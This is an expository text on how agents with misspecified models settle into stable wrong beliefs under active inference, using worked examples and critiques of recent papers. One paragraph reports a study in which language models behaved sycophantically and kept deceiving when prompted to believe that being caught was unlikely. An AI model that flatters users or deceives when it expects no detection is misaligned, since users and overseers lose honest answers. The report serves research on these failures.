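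## When a misspecified model is stable

The simulated bacterium that tumbled constantly kept doing so because its model led it to tumble, and the data from tumbling couldn't correct the model's mistake about running. An agent's model is stable when it leads the agent to repeat the same actions and no other setting of its parameters would fit the data from those actions better. Mathematicians call this a fixed point, because another round of acting and learning doesn't change the agent's behaviour or beliefs.

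### Untested beliefs and excluded truths

The bacterium could have represented the truth about running, and so could the diner who gave up on a good restaurant, since she began by treating every success rate as possible. In 1993, the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine called this situation a self-confirming equilibrium. The agent correctly predicts the results of everything it does and is wrong only about actions it doesn't take.

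Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, extended the idea to agents whose models exclude the truth. Their definition covers games with several players, but it is simpler for one agent. Let f(a) again be the share of the time that the agent takes action a, and let θ be a setting of its model's parameters. The misfit between the model and the environment is

D(f, θ) = Σ f(a) KL[p*(o|a) || p_θ(o|a)]

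The behaviour f is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if the agent can hold a belief about θ that meets two conditions:

- Every action the agent takes has the highest expected payoff under the belief.
- The belief gives probability only to settings that minimise D(f, θ).

D is the part of average surprisal that learning can reduce while behaviour stays the same, so the second condition describes what a passive learner would end up believing from the same data. A self-confirming equilibrium also requires the agent to predict the consequences of the actions it takes exactly right. Esponda and Pouzo prove that every Berk-Nash equilibrium is self-confirming if the model class includes the truth, but otherwise the agent may stay wrong even about the consequences of actions it takes regularly.

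They also show that an agent's behaviour can settle only on a Berk-Nash equilibrium if the agent updates by Bayes' rule, chooses whatever seems best at the moment, and has small random variations in its payoffs. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the behaviour will settle.

### Two fishing sites

Suppose a fisherman can fish at site A, where he makes a catch on 60% of days, or at site B, where he would make one on 80%. He learns A's rate from experience, but he assumes that B's rate is always 20 percentage points lower than A's. After years at A, he correctly puts its rate at 60% and therefore puts B's at 40%, so he stays at A, where he predicts his catches as well as anybody could.

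Suppose a flood then forces him to spend a season at B. He makes a catch on 80% of days, concludes that the rate at A must now be 1.0, and returns to A as soon as he can. The table shows the setting that fits best in the long run for different mixtures of the two sites.

| Share of days at B | Inferred rate at A (true rate 0.6) | Implied rate at B (true rate 0.8) | Avoidable surprisal per day, in nats |
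| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0 |
| One in ten | 0.638 | 0.438 | 0.030 |
| Half | 0.768 | 0.568 | 0.095 |
| All | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0 |

The fisherman's model fits perfectly if he fishes only at A or only at B. If he fishes at both, his observations conflict with the model, and he can only adjust it to a compromise that is wrong about both sites. Every setting of the model ranks A above B, so no catch at either site gives him a reason to move. Going back to A removes the avoidable surprisal, along with the evidence that something is wrong.

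His sister has separate beliefs about the two sites. She knows A well, but her estimate of 0.4 for B rests on only five days, two of them good. Until the flood, she stays at A like her brother and makes the same predictions. If she spends ten days at B after the flood and makes a catch on eight of them, her estimate rises to 10/15, or 0.67, and she stays at B. Three good days in a row would have put B ahead.

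Before the flood, both are in a self-confirming equilibrium, because both predict correctly at the site they use. Only the sister's model can represent B as the better site. An observer could therefore measure the accuracy of their predictions for years without finding out which of them could learn.

### Wrong about what happens every day

The fisherman cannot detect his error while he stays at A. Esponda and Pouzo also analyse an instructor who is wrong about data he sees all the time. He watches a student perform, gives praise or criticism, and watches the student perform again. The two performances are independent, so his feedback has no effect. But he assumes the student would do as well as before if not for his feedback. He therefore overlooks regression to the mean, the tendency of very good or bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

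Suppose performances follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The instructor wants the next performance to be good, but dislikes giving dishonest feedback. If he dislikes criticising a performance of 0.5 as much as he dislikes a loss of 1 in the next performance, and dislikes other dishonest feedback in proportion, he ends up criticising every performance below 0.88, which is 81% of them. Honest feedback would mean criticising half. The students he criticises then improve by 0.33 on average, and those he praises get worse by 1.43, so he thinks criticism works.

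His predictions remain poor, with about 0.26 nats of avoidable surprisal per student. He has already found the best setting of his model, so observing more students won't improve his predictions. His own behaviour also affects the size of his error. Because he praises only outstanding performances, the decline after praise is steeper than it would be if he praised every performance above average.

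A misspecified model can also lead to the best possible action. In another of their examples, a worker wrongly assumes that the tax on an extra pound is the same at every income, when it rises with income. She fits a straight line to her tax bills. If her income varies around its average in a bell curve, the slope of the line equals the true average tax on an extra pound at her level of income. Her decision depends only on this quantity, so she works exactly as much as a worker who understood the system. If she instead wrongly assumed that tax was a fixed proportion of income, she would underestimate the tax on extra earnings and work too much.

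### Applying this to active inference

Esponda and Pouzo wrote about economic decisions, so applying their theory to active inference is an interpretation, not a theorem. The agent's approximate posterior over its parameters replaces the belief about θ, and expected free energy replaces payoff, with ln p(o|C) as the value of each observation. A model is then stable if it minimises average free energy on the data from the policies that score best under it.

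This interpretation works only if the agent keeps its preferences out of its predictions. The walker who multiplied her forecast by her desires became too confident of sun. Beliefs formed this way don't minimise D, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. The interpretation also assumes a fixed payoff. If the agent learns its preference prior from what it usually observes, as an animal might get used to a dark room, its present habits become more attractive the longer it keeps them.

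Expected free energy also rewards information, which ordinary payoffs don't. This could lead the fisherman's sister to try B even without a flood. By the usual formula, she expects a day at B to give her 0.090 nats of information about its rate, and another day at A to give her almost none. Suppose her preference prior gives a catch a probability of 0.6. Going to B then has an expected loss of 0.2 × ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.081 nats, which is less than the 0.090 nats she expects to gain in information, so she goes. If her prior gives a catch a probability of 0.9, the expected loss is 0.439 nats, and she stays at A.

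Even the more curious sister might not learn the truth. If she plans only one day ahead and catches nothing on her first day at B, which happens one time in five, she expects a second visit to give her 0.075 nats of information. That is less than the 0.108 nats she expects to lose by going, so she returns to A for good. An agent that planned further ahead would give more weight to how it could use the information.

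Curiosity does not help her brother in this way, because his model ties the two rates together and each day at A also makes him more certain about B. After 1,000 days at A, he expects to gain only about 0.0005 nats of information from a day at either site. He is therefore falsely confident about B, which he has never visited, and the information term is too small to send him there.

Randomness in choosing actions has a similar effect. Many active inference agents choose policies at random, giving lower probabilities to those with higher expected free energy. An agent that keeps trying every action now and then will eventually correct an untested belief if its model can represent the truth. The fisherman would only move from the first row of the table towards the second.

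Esponda and Pouzo assume exact Bayesian updating, so an agent with an approximate posterior may settle on a setting that doesn't minimise D. They also study a choice repeated under the same conditions, whereas the bacterium's turns and runs change the conditions for its next choice. *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (2024) uses a version of the equilibrium for problems where actions change later conditions. This version weights the error for each state and action by how often the agent is in that state and takes that action.

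### What keeps a wrong model in place

A wrong model is likely to last if all of these conditions hold:

- The agent's predictions are accurate for the actions it takes, or no other setting of its model would make them better.
- Its mistaken beliefs deter it from testing the alternatives, or lead it to misread the results.
- It isn't comparing its model with a rival that could explain the data better.
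- The environment doesn't punish the error severely enough to remove the agent or force it to behave differently.

The last condition depends on how much the agent needs. If the fisherman can survive by catching fish on half his days, he can keep his mistaken model for life. If he needs to catch fish on 70% of days, he will go hungry at A even though his model predicts his catches perfectly.

Stable errors also differ in which disturbances they survive. The man who thinks his new colleague is cold assumes that her replies don't depend on how he greets her. Suppose he greets her warmly if he thinks the chance of a friendly reply is at least 0.5, and curtly otherwise. Both curtness and warmth are then stable, because he puts the chance at 0.2 if he has always been curt and at 0.9 if he has always been warm.

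After 100 curt greetings, he would need about 75 warm ones to raise his estimate to 0.5. A short campaign of politeness would therefore fail, and the longer he had been curt, the longer a successful one would have to be.

| Stable error | More of the usual observations | The usual choice gets worse | A long forced trial of the alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The sister's low estimate of B | Survives | Ends if A's rate falls well below 0.4, because she tries B | Ends, because she learns that B is better |
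| The fisherman's assumption that B is worse | Survives | Survives, because he lowers his estimate of B too | Survives, because he raises his estimate of A too |
| The man's assumption that greetings don't matter | Survives | Survives, because he thinks his colleague has become colder | Survives, but he starts to greet her warmly |

Jin describes a 2021 theorem by Fudenberg, Giacomo Lanzani and Philipp Strack that explains the difference between the sister and the fisherman. They call an action uniformly stable if learning leads to it with high probability from every starting belief close enough to the best-fitting settings. An action is uniformly stable exactly when it is the only best choice under every one of those settings. For the fisherman at A, the only best-fitting setting is a rate of 0.6, which favours A. For his sister, a rate of 0.6 at A is compatible with any rate at B, including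 0.8, so some starting beliefs that fit her data perfectly would send her to B.

### When beliefs keep changing

Sometimes each action produces data that make a different action look better. Esponda and Pouzo give the example of a seller who can charge a price of 2 or 10. He sells 34 units on average at the low price and 2 at the high price, so his average revenue is 68 at the low price and 20 at the high price. He assumes that sales equal a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The correct values are a = 42 and b = 4, which his model excludes.

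Neither price is stable on its own. If he always charges 2, the best fit is a = 40 and b = 3. This predicts sales of 10 at the high price and revenue of 100, so he raises the price. If he always charges 10, every line that fits his data predicts revenue of at least 53 at the low price, more than the 20 he is getting, so he lowers the price.

In the only equilibrium, the seller mixes between the two prices, charging the high price of 10 with probability 1/36. His best-fitting line then predicts revenue of 66.7 at either price, so he has no reason to prefer one. If he charged the high price more often, the line fitted to his data would predict more revenue from the low price, and if he charged it less often, the line would predict more from the high price. The proportions can therefore settle down while he keeps switching between prices, even though his revenue predictions for both remain wrong.

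Jin shows that cycles can occur even when the model includes the truth. His worker with a disappointing career gradually comes to believe that she has no ability. If she is a scientist who thinks that scientific ability is a handicap in management, she then becomes a manager. Her results there show that she does have ability, so she returns to science, where the data slowly lead her to believe again that she has none.

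Her periods in science should get longer each time. The odds there shift very slowly towards self-blame, and each period in management provides strong evidence against it. But by Jin's theorem, she can't settle permanently in either career.

Learning can drive an agent away from a good decision. In another of Jin's examples, a person who underestimates her own ability has to make several decisions that each take effort. If she gets them all exactly right, small changes to them would not affect her results. She would see the same thing if her decisions never mattered, and when there are three or more decisions, Bayesian updating increasingly favours the simpler explanation that they don't matter. She then goes back to an option that takes no effort. Her results get worse, but because she underestimated her ability, they are still no worse than she expected.

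### Very small misspecifications

An almost correct model does not always lead to almost correct beliefs. Jin shows this with a version of the worker's problem in which the worker observes but has no actions to choose. Her two measures of success now have averages of q(c − d)³ and q(q − c)³, where q is her ability, c is her circumstances and d is a known constant. A third measure is a penalty for any mismatch between ability and circumstances. Its average in her model is −m², where m = q(q − c).

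If the true averages are all zero, her model can represent them exactly, and she comes to believe that she has ability d but her circumstances cancel it. Now suppose the third average is a small positive number τ. Her model excludes this, because a penalty can't be positive. In the long run she becomes convinced that she has no ability, however small τ is.

The two explanations still fit equally well, but fewer settings near the explanation based on circumstances now fit almost as well as it does. Settings near the self-blaming explanation are hardly affected. The change occurs because the third measure adds (τ + m²)²/2 to the divergence. When τ is zero, this term is m⁴/2, which is negligible for a slight mismatch. When τ is positive, it also contains τm², which is much larger than m⁴/2 if m is small enough.

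This sudden change happens only in the limit of infinite data. The extra term begins to matter after roughly 1/τ² observations, or about a million if τ is 0.001. After that, the odds in favour of self-blame grow roughly as the sixth root of the number of observations, so a tenfold increase in the odds takes a million times as much data. The example shows that small misspecifications are not always harmless in the long run, but the effect poses little danger to an agent with an ordinary lifespan.

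### Evolution and false models

*Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) examines when natural selection would remove agents with false models. In the 2025 version of the paper, agents from two groups with different models meet in pairs to play a game, learn from the results, and choose what seems best. The groups grow or shrink according to their actual payoffs. One group's model is evolutionarily stable against the other's if its members' average payoff is at least as high as the other group's whenever the other group is small enough.

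False models can invade because other players respond to them. Suppose two sellers each decide how much to produce, and the price is 12 minus their total output. Two sellers with correct models would each produce 4 and earn 16. Now suppose a newcomer thinks the price is an unknown constant minus half his own output, and that his rival's output has no effect. If a rival with a correct model knows the newcomer will produce 6, the rival does best to produce 3, so the price is 3. The newcomer then infers that the constant is 6, which makes 6 his best output according to his model. He earns 18, more than the 16 that sellers with correct models earn against each other.

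The newcomer's ability to learn matters when the market can change. If the market doubles, so that the price is 24 minus total output, he infers that the number is 12, produces 12 and earns 72, while correct sellers earn 64 each when they compete with each other. A newcomer who was permanently convinced that the number was 6 would still produce 6 and earn only 54. If both markets were equally common, he would do worse on average than the correct sellers. Kevin He and Jonathan Libgober prove a more general result: under certain conditions on the games, only false models that leave room for learning can invade a population with correct ones.

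A model's success can also depend on how common it is. If nearly all sellers shared the newcomer's illusion, each would produce 4.8 and earn 11.5, and a rare seller with a correct model would earn 13. He and Libgober show that the opposite, which they call stability reversal, is also possible. A false model can do badly while rare but well once common, because its adherents learn more useful beliefs from playing against each other.

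These advantages come from how other players respond. The fisherman gains nothing from his mistake, because B's catch rate doesn't depend on his beliefs about it, and anyone who knew both rates would catch more than he does. Selection would therefore work against his model if the size of the catch affected survival. The argument from survival is most convincing in cases like his, where the environment doesn't react to the agent's beliefs and errors harm the agent.

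### An application to language models

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to sycophancy in language models, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. Its theoretical agent assumes that if agreement earns approval with probability θ, honest correction earns it with probability 1 − θ, so like the fisherman it can't learn about its two options separately. Correction is then the only stable behaviour if it earns approval more than half the time and agreement earns it less than half the time. If both earn it more than half the time, both are stable, and if both earn it less than half the time, the agent alternates. Xu and colleagues tested six models: Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. For each of 100 combinations of approval rates, a model made 50 choices in a row while seeing its ten most recent results,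 and the patterns broadly matched the predictions. In another experiment, instructions were meant to restrict the models' beliefs about the risk of being caught deceiving. Models steered towards believing the risk was at most 10% kept deceiving almost every time, even when the true risk was close to 100%. Xu and colleagues conclude that safety depends on an agent's priors and not on the size of its rewards, but their tests don't establish this. The instructions supplied the beliefs, so the deception results may only show that the models follow instructions despite contrary evidence. In the sycophancy test, a model that simply repeated a choice after approval and switched after disapproval would also switch most when both approval rates were low. The models' parameters never changed during either experiment, so neither shows that training produces sycophancy or deception in the way the theory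 describes.

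## What corrects a stable wrong model

A season at site B corrected the fisherman's sister but not the fisherman, because only her model could represent B as the better site. The right data is enough to correct an agent like her, and curiosity may lead the agent to collect it, but an agent like the fisherman needs a different model.

### When curiosity leads to the truth

Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, set out conditions under which an agent that minimises expected free energy learns the truth. Their agent has a list of hypotheses, one of which is true. At each step it takes the action with the highest value of

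β × (expected information about the hypotheses) − (expected penalty)

The penalty is a number that is never negative and is higher for less desirable observations. The curiosity coefficient, β, sets how much penalty the agent will accept for one nat of information. The theorem has three conditions:

- The entropy of the agent's prior, H, is finite.
- For the action it takes, the wrong hypotheses predict a higher penalty than the true one does, by at least A on average.
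- β is large enough that, for at least one action, the information is worth at least as much as the expected penalty.

If these conditions hold at every step, the agent's expected belief in all the wrong hypotheses together falls to ε within T steps, provided that

T ≥ βH / (Aε)

If β and A change over time, the formula uses the largest β and the smallest A. For ten equally likely hypotheses, H is ln 10, or 2.303 nats. With β = 2, A = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the agent needs 2 × 2.303 / 0.005, or about 921 steps.

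The proof works because the agent has a limited amount to learn. The condition on β ensures that the expected penalty of the chosen action is at most β times the information the agent expects from it. The condition on penalties ensures that this expected penalty is at least A times the agent's belief in wrong hypotheses. So at any step, that belief is at most β/A times the expected information. Since the agent can't expect to gain more than its initial uncertainty of H nats in total, it can't keep believing wrong hypotheses for long.

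This argument bounds the average over the T steps, so it shows that the expected belief in wrong hypotheses is at most ε at some step. However, Li and colleagues state the theorem for step T.

They also checked the theorem's qualitative predictions in a small simulated environment, averaging over five runs for each setting. The agent learned faster when its prior gave the true hypothesis more weight and when the penalties predicted by the hypotheses differed more. It stopped making progress when the true hypothesis predicted a higher penalty than the wrong ones, and it didn't learn reliably when β was very low.

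### Which probabilities the bound uses

The limit of H nats on an agent's total information gain holds only on average over the observations the agent predicts. If the observations come from the true hypothesis, the agent's uncertainty can rise. An agent that gives a false hypothesis a probability of 0.9 has an entropy of 0.325 nats. As evidence lowers that probability to 0.5, the entropy rises to 0.693 nats, because the agent has to become less sure before it can change its mind.

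The proof doesn't specify which probabilities its averages use, and the result can't follow if they are the agent's own. Averaged over the agent's own predictions, its belief in a hypothesis is the same after an observation as before, because an agent that expected the evidence to favour a hypothesis should already believe it more. In the example with ten hypotheses, the expected combined belief in the nine wrong ones would therefore stay at 0.9 and never fall to 0.05.

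Using the true probabilities throughout and allowing more time repairs the bound. The agent's prediction is a weighted average over its ten hypotheses, and the true one has a weight of 0.1. Any quantity that can't be negative is therefore at most ten times as large on average under the truth as under the agent's prediction. Expected information can't be negative, so its total under the truth is at most 10H, and the agent needs about 9,210 steps instead of 921. In general, the repaired bound is the original divided by the prior probability of the truth.

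### How much curiosity is enough

Suppose the fisherman has a cousin who knows that A gives a catch on 60% of days. She thinks B gives one on either 80% or 20% of days, and the true figure is 80%. The penalty is 1 for a day without a catch and 0 for a day with one.

| Her belief in the truth about B | Information she expects from a day at B, in nats | β at which she goes to B | β that the theorem requires |
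| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.008 | 48 | 97 |
| 0.10 | 0.073 | 4.7 | 10.2 |
| 0.50 | 0.193 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.95 | 0.039 | Any | 5.9 |

The more firmly she believes the falsehood, the more curious she has to be to test it. In the first two rows, the theorem requires about twice as much curiosity as she needs, which is consistent with Li and colleagues' warning that their conditions may be stricter than necessary. The bound is also loose. If her belief in the truth starts at 0.01 and β is 100, the original formula gives 187 steps and the repaired one 18,700, but about nine typical days at B would raise that belief to 0.95.

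The required β rises again in the last row because she has little left to learn, but a day at B can still end without a catch. As she approaches certainty, the required β grows without limit, so no fixed β can satisfy the condition indefinitely in this example. Li and colleagues suggest raising β when the expected information is small. But in one of their experiments, where an agent had to identify features of a chemical plume without saturating its sensors, too high a β led to worse estimates.

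The condition on penalties is also narrow, because it requires the truth to be better than the agent believes, as it is for the cousin. Hypotheses that predict different observations but the same penalty don't meet it. If B were the poor site and she believed it was the good one, the theorem wouldn't apply, but she would find out anyway because she would go there.

### Certainty removes curiosity

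An agent calculates expected information from its own model, so it expects none from testing something it is certain of. The child who thinks that the refrigerator light is always on could leave a phone inside to film it with the door closed. If she thinks the light has a 0.01 probability of going out, she expects 0.056 nats of information from filming and none from opening the door again. If she thinks the probability is zero, she expects none from either, and no value of β would make her want to film.

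In the chemotaxis experiment, curiosity stopped a bacterium from tumbling constantly, but the bacterium's model could represent the truth about running. The fisherman's model excludes the truth about B, and his case shows how badly Li and colleagues' guarantees can fail when a model is misspecified. They acknowledge that the guarantees may weaken for such models.

Suppose he cared only about information. A day's fishing tells him more about his one unknown rate at the site where he thinks the result is more predictable, because there is less noise. If he thinks the rate at A is 0.7, he puts B at 0.5, so A is more informative. B becomes more informative if he lowers his estimates to, say, 0.55 for A and 0.35 for B. He therefore goes to B whenever his estimate for A falls below 0.6, and the frequent catches there soon raise that estimate again.

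On a rough calculation, he would spend only about 100 of his first 10,000 days at B. His model would predict about 40 catches on those days, but he would make about 80. Curiosity would have led him to strong evidence against his model, but he would have no way to use it, because he would treat each unexpected catch as evidence about the rate at both sites, and his many days at A would keep his estimate close to 0.6.

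### What information-seeking costs

An agent also has to do well while it learns. Regret is the total reward an agent loses compared with one that knew the environment from the start. If regret keeps growing in proportion to time, the agent never stops making mistakes that lose it reward.

In *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, Kandemir and Çelikok (2026) analyse regret in environments with finitely many states, where an agent must learn how its actions change the state. They prove that the usual information term shrinks too fast. After n trials of an action, the typical error in its estimated value is proportional to 1/√n, but the information the agent expects to gain from another trial is proportional to 1/n.

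For an action that succeeds 80% of the time, the typical error in the agent's estimate of that rate after 100 trials is 0.04, and the expected information from another trial is about 0.005 nats. After 10,000 trials, the error is 0.004 and the expected information is about 0.00005 nats. A run of bad luck can therefore lower the best action's score by far more than the information term adds, and an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action may then give up the best one permanently. For any fixed weight on information, Kandemir and Çelikok construct a four-state environment in which, with a probability of at least 1/24, the agent almost entirely stops taking the best action.

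Agents that choose partly at random never abandon an action completely. But if the randomness stays constant, they keep taking bad actions at a steady rate, so their regret again grows in proportion to time.

Kandemir and Çelikok's remedy is to use the square root of the expected information, which shrinks as 1/√n. They multiply it by the range of values at stake and a factor that grows very slowly. Regret then grows only as the square root of time, as long as the agent doesn't treat states that differ in important ways as the same. The guarantee is still weaker than the one for Bayes-UCBVI, a reinforcement learning method that tracks uncertainty about the value of each action directly. They conclude that if the rewards are fixed, seeking information is a disadvantage without the correction and no advantage with it. (They are comparing guarantees, so an agent could still do better on a particular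 task.)

The corrected term does have an advantage when somebody chooses new goals after seeing the agent's data. Knowing how actions change the state is useful for any goal, whereas an estimate of value may be wrong for the next one. Kandemir and Çelikok show that in this setting Bayes-UCBVI can also get stuck not choosing the best action.

These results don't contradict Li and colleagues, who also prove a bound on regret. Their condition makes β rise as the expected information falls, whereas the lockout result concerns a fixed weight.

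An agent can also be curious about the wrong thing. Kandemir and Çelikok describe an agent that prefers a worse action because that action leads to many different observations, each of which teaches the agent something about what its states look like. Similarly, someone waiting for a train could keep learning new things by watching the other passengers, and miss the train because she never looked at the departure board.

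### Comparing the fisherman's model with a rival

Bayesian model comparison treats whole models as hypotheses. The probability a model gives the data is called its evidence, and the ratio of two models' evidence multiplies the prior odds between them. A model's free energy over all the data approximates the negative logarithm of its evidence, so a free energy 3 nats lower than a rival's multiplies the odds in the model's favour by about 20.

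Suppose the fisherman fishes for 50 days at each site, with catches at the true rates, 30 at A and 40 at B. A model with separate rates fits these catches about 0.095 nats a day better than his does, or 9.5 nats in total, but it has an extra parameter. A common approximation of the complexity penalty for a parameter is half the logarithm of the number of observations, which is ½ ln 100, or 2.3 nats. The separate-rates model is still ahead by 7.2 nats, which gives odds of about 1,300 to 1 in its favour.

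A more exact answer depends on the priors. The table assumes that both models treat every rate from 0.2 to 1 as equally likely for A, and that the separate-rates model treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely for B. It also assumes that the fisherman fishes for 100 days in each case and that catches come in the true proportions.

| Days at B | Evidence for separate rates, in nats | Odds in favour of separate rates |
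| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 2 to 1 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 7 to 1 |
| 20 | 4.1 | 60 to 1 |
| 50 | 8.0 | 3,000 to 1 |

If he never goes to B, the two models make the same predictions, and the extra parameter incurs no penalty because no observation changes it. The odds between them stay where they started, however long he fishes. But curiosity alone would take him to B on 100 days in 10,000, which would be enough to put the separate-rates model ahead by about 30 nats.

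He has to consider the rival model because he would not notice the error from his own surprisal. His surprisal is 0.673 nats a day if he fishes only at A and 0.682 if he divides his time equally, so his catches seem about as predictable either way. He can learn that the second figure could have been 0.587 only by comparing his model with the rival.

The comparison is fair only if both models have to predict the same thing. Kandemir and Çelikok analyse agents that learn which states to treat as the same, and that judge each grouping by how well it predicts its own labels. They show that such agents can keep a harmful grouping indefinitely. For example, if a woman puts edible and poisonous mushrooms in a single category, she will always be right to predict that the next one she picks will belong to it, so her predictions will never reveal a problem with the grouping. Kandemir and Çelikok recommend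 judging every grouping by how well it predicts the value of actions, which for mushrooms would include the effects of eating them.

### Removing parts of a model

A model with separate rates includes the fisherman's model as a special case, the one in which A is always 20 percentage points better than B. Bayesian model reduction uses this relationship to save work. The agent fits only the larger model, called the full model, and then calculates the evidence for smaller ones that differ from it only in their priors:

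evidence for reduced model / evidence for full model = average of (reduced prior / full prior)

The average runs over the full model's posterior for its parameters. If the reduced model fixes a quantity at a single value, the right-hand side is the posterior density at that value divided by the prior density there. With the priors used for the table, the density at a 20-point advantage for A is 1 before any fishing and about 0.0003 after 50 days at each site. The sister could therefore reject her brother's model by 3,000 to 1 without fitting it. He can't derive her model from his in the same way, because reduction can only remove possibilities.

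Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, combine reduction with curiosity. Their simulated agent plays a game with three coloured balls and can look at only one at a time. It has to name the correct colour, which is the left ball's colour if the centre ball is red, the right ball's colour if the centre ball is blue, and green if the centre ball is green.

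The agent understands the game except for the rule that determines which ball to match. It considers 81 candidate rules, each of which makes the answer depend on the colour of one particular ball. As it plays, it uses model reduction to calculate the probability of each rule. Its expected free energy includes the information it expects to gain about the rules, so it looks for observations that would distinguish between them. It adopts a rule when the log odds in favour of that rule exceed 16 nats, which is odds of nearly nine million to one.

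Friston and colleagues ran 64 games. The agent took 19.4 rounds on average to settle on a rule, compared with 28.5 when it sought information only about the balls, and not about rules or parameters. Seeking all three kinds of information was slower in only five games. This comparison removed curiosity about rules and parameters together, so it doesn't show how much curiosity about rules contributed. In a single game where they removed only curiosity about rules, the agent was still undecided between two rules after 32 rounds.

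In one of the 64 games, the agent adopted a wrong rule in the sixth round. With exact probabilities and a threshold of 16 nats, this should happen less than once in 100,000 games, so the method's approximations probably overstate the evidence. The agent also had no reason to avoid wrong answers while investigating, because its preference for correct ones took effect only after it chose a rule. This makes the task much easier than the fisherman's, since he has to catch fish while he learns.

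Limiting the candidates to 81 also helped a great deal. If every combination of balls, gaze and answer could be either correct or incorrect, there would be 2⁴³² possible rules. Friston and colleagues reduced this number by assuming that the rule matches colours and that a single ball indicates which one to match. The true rule fits these assumptions. They call the question of where alternative models come from "an outstanding issue".

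### Adding parts to a model

An agent whose model is too simple needs to make it larger. *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* (Friston, Parr and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to find a model of the right size. One starts with too many parts and prunes them, while the other starts with almost nothing and adds a state or parameter only when the existing ones can't explain an observation. The paper suggests that brains do both, and its agent grows a model and then prunes it while learning a small arcade game.

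They also treat the decision to enlarge a model as an action, so the odds between two models depend partly on expected free energy. This favours models in which states and observations are closely related, and models that lead the agent to expect what it prefers. Suppose an agent's preference prior gives a catch a probability of 0.9. If one model predicts a catch on 80% of days and another on 60%, the first gets an advantage of 0.44 nats when this term has full weight. The advantage doesn't grow with the number of observations, so enough data will overcome it, but it lets preference influence which model the agent adopts.

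The way the agent learns the game also makes its model selective. It begins with random moves, which it uses to learn how its observations relate to its hidden states. It then learns the model's parameters only from periods of play that include a reward, and it keeps only states that can lead to one. These choices help it find a route from one reward to the next, but they discard evidence about the rest of the game.

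*Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (Van de Maele, Verbelen and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can benefit from adding to its model. The simulated agent has to visit four places in a maze in a fixed order to collect rewards. The places change from one task to the next, but the rewards always form a repeating cycle. The agent learns this cycle once and keeps separate maps that link the cycle's four steps to places. It adds a new map when the average log probability of its observations falls below −5. When it meets an old task again, it usually reuses the old map.

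They tested the agent with several maps on 40 tasks drawn at random from a set of 20, so many came up more than once. It learned faster than an agent that had to relearn its only map for every task. When all 40 tasks were different, the two agents did about equally well, as expected with nothing to reuse. At the start of each task, the simulation reset the first agent's belief about which map applied, which helped it a little.

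A fixed threshold works well here because an old map fails badly in a new task. It would help the fisherman little, because his surprisal hardly changes when his model is wrong. He would have to try a second rate before he had any sign that he needed one.

Van de Maele and colleagues also tested a harder version of the task, in which the second and fourth rewards are in the same place. From there, the agent has to go to the first or the third place, depending on where it has just been. Agents that represented the shared place with a single state struggled throughout. Agents with two states for it did almost as well as possible, because they could use a different state for each time the cycle reached that place. But the researchers supplied the second state, so the experiment shows that the right structure helps, but not how an agent would discover that it needed a second state.

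### Errors that remain

Curiosity and model comparison can't help an agent find a model that nobody has proposed. The agent could add a state to its model whenever something seems inexplicable. This would help the farmer who has never heard of root worms only if her harvests seemed inexplicable, but acid soil explains most of them fairly well. An agent could also propose changes at random and test each one, but the number of possible models grows very quickly with their size. It therefore has to restrict which models it tests, and any restriction may exclude the true one.

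Other people can sometimes supply the rival model that a person lacks. Chamberlin describes therapy as a way of replacing a client's model with a more complex and more accurate one, in which the symptom is necessary in some situations but not in others. Suppose a man never speaks in meetings because speaking up as a child always got him into trouble. In his model, speaking up is equally likely to cause trouble everywhere, much as the fisherman's model ties two sites together. A therapist might lead him to consider separate rates for his parents' house and the office. Chamberlin proposes this as a theory of how therapy works and doesn't test whether clients' models change this way.

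A rival model also doesn't help if no available action can distinguish it from the current one. For the sailor who can't land at the lighthouse, every action has zero expected information gain about whether the lamp rotates or is on a timer.

An agent would also be wise to refuse some tests. Suppose the forager who avoids all mushrooms comes to think that one kind is equally likely to be safe or deadly. Eating one would settle the question and give her 0.693 nats of information. But if her preference prior gives death a probability of one in a million, the expected loss is 0.5 × 13.8, or 6.9 nats, so she doesn't eat it. If that kind is safe, minimising expected free energy keeps her from ever finding out.
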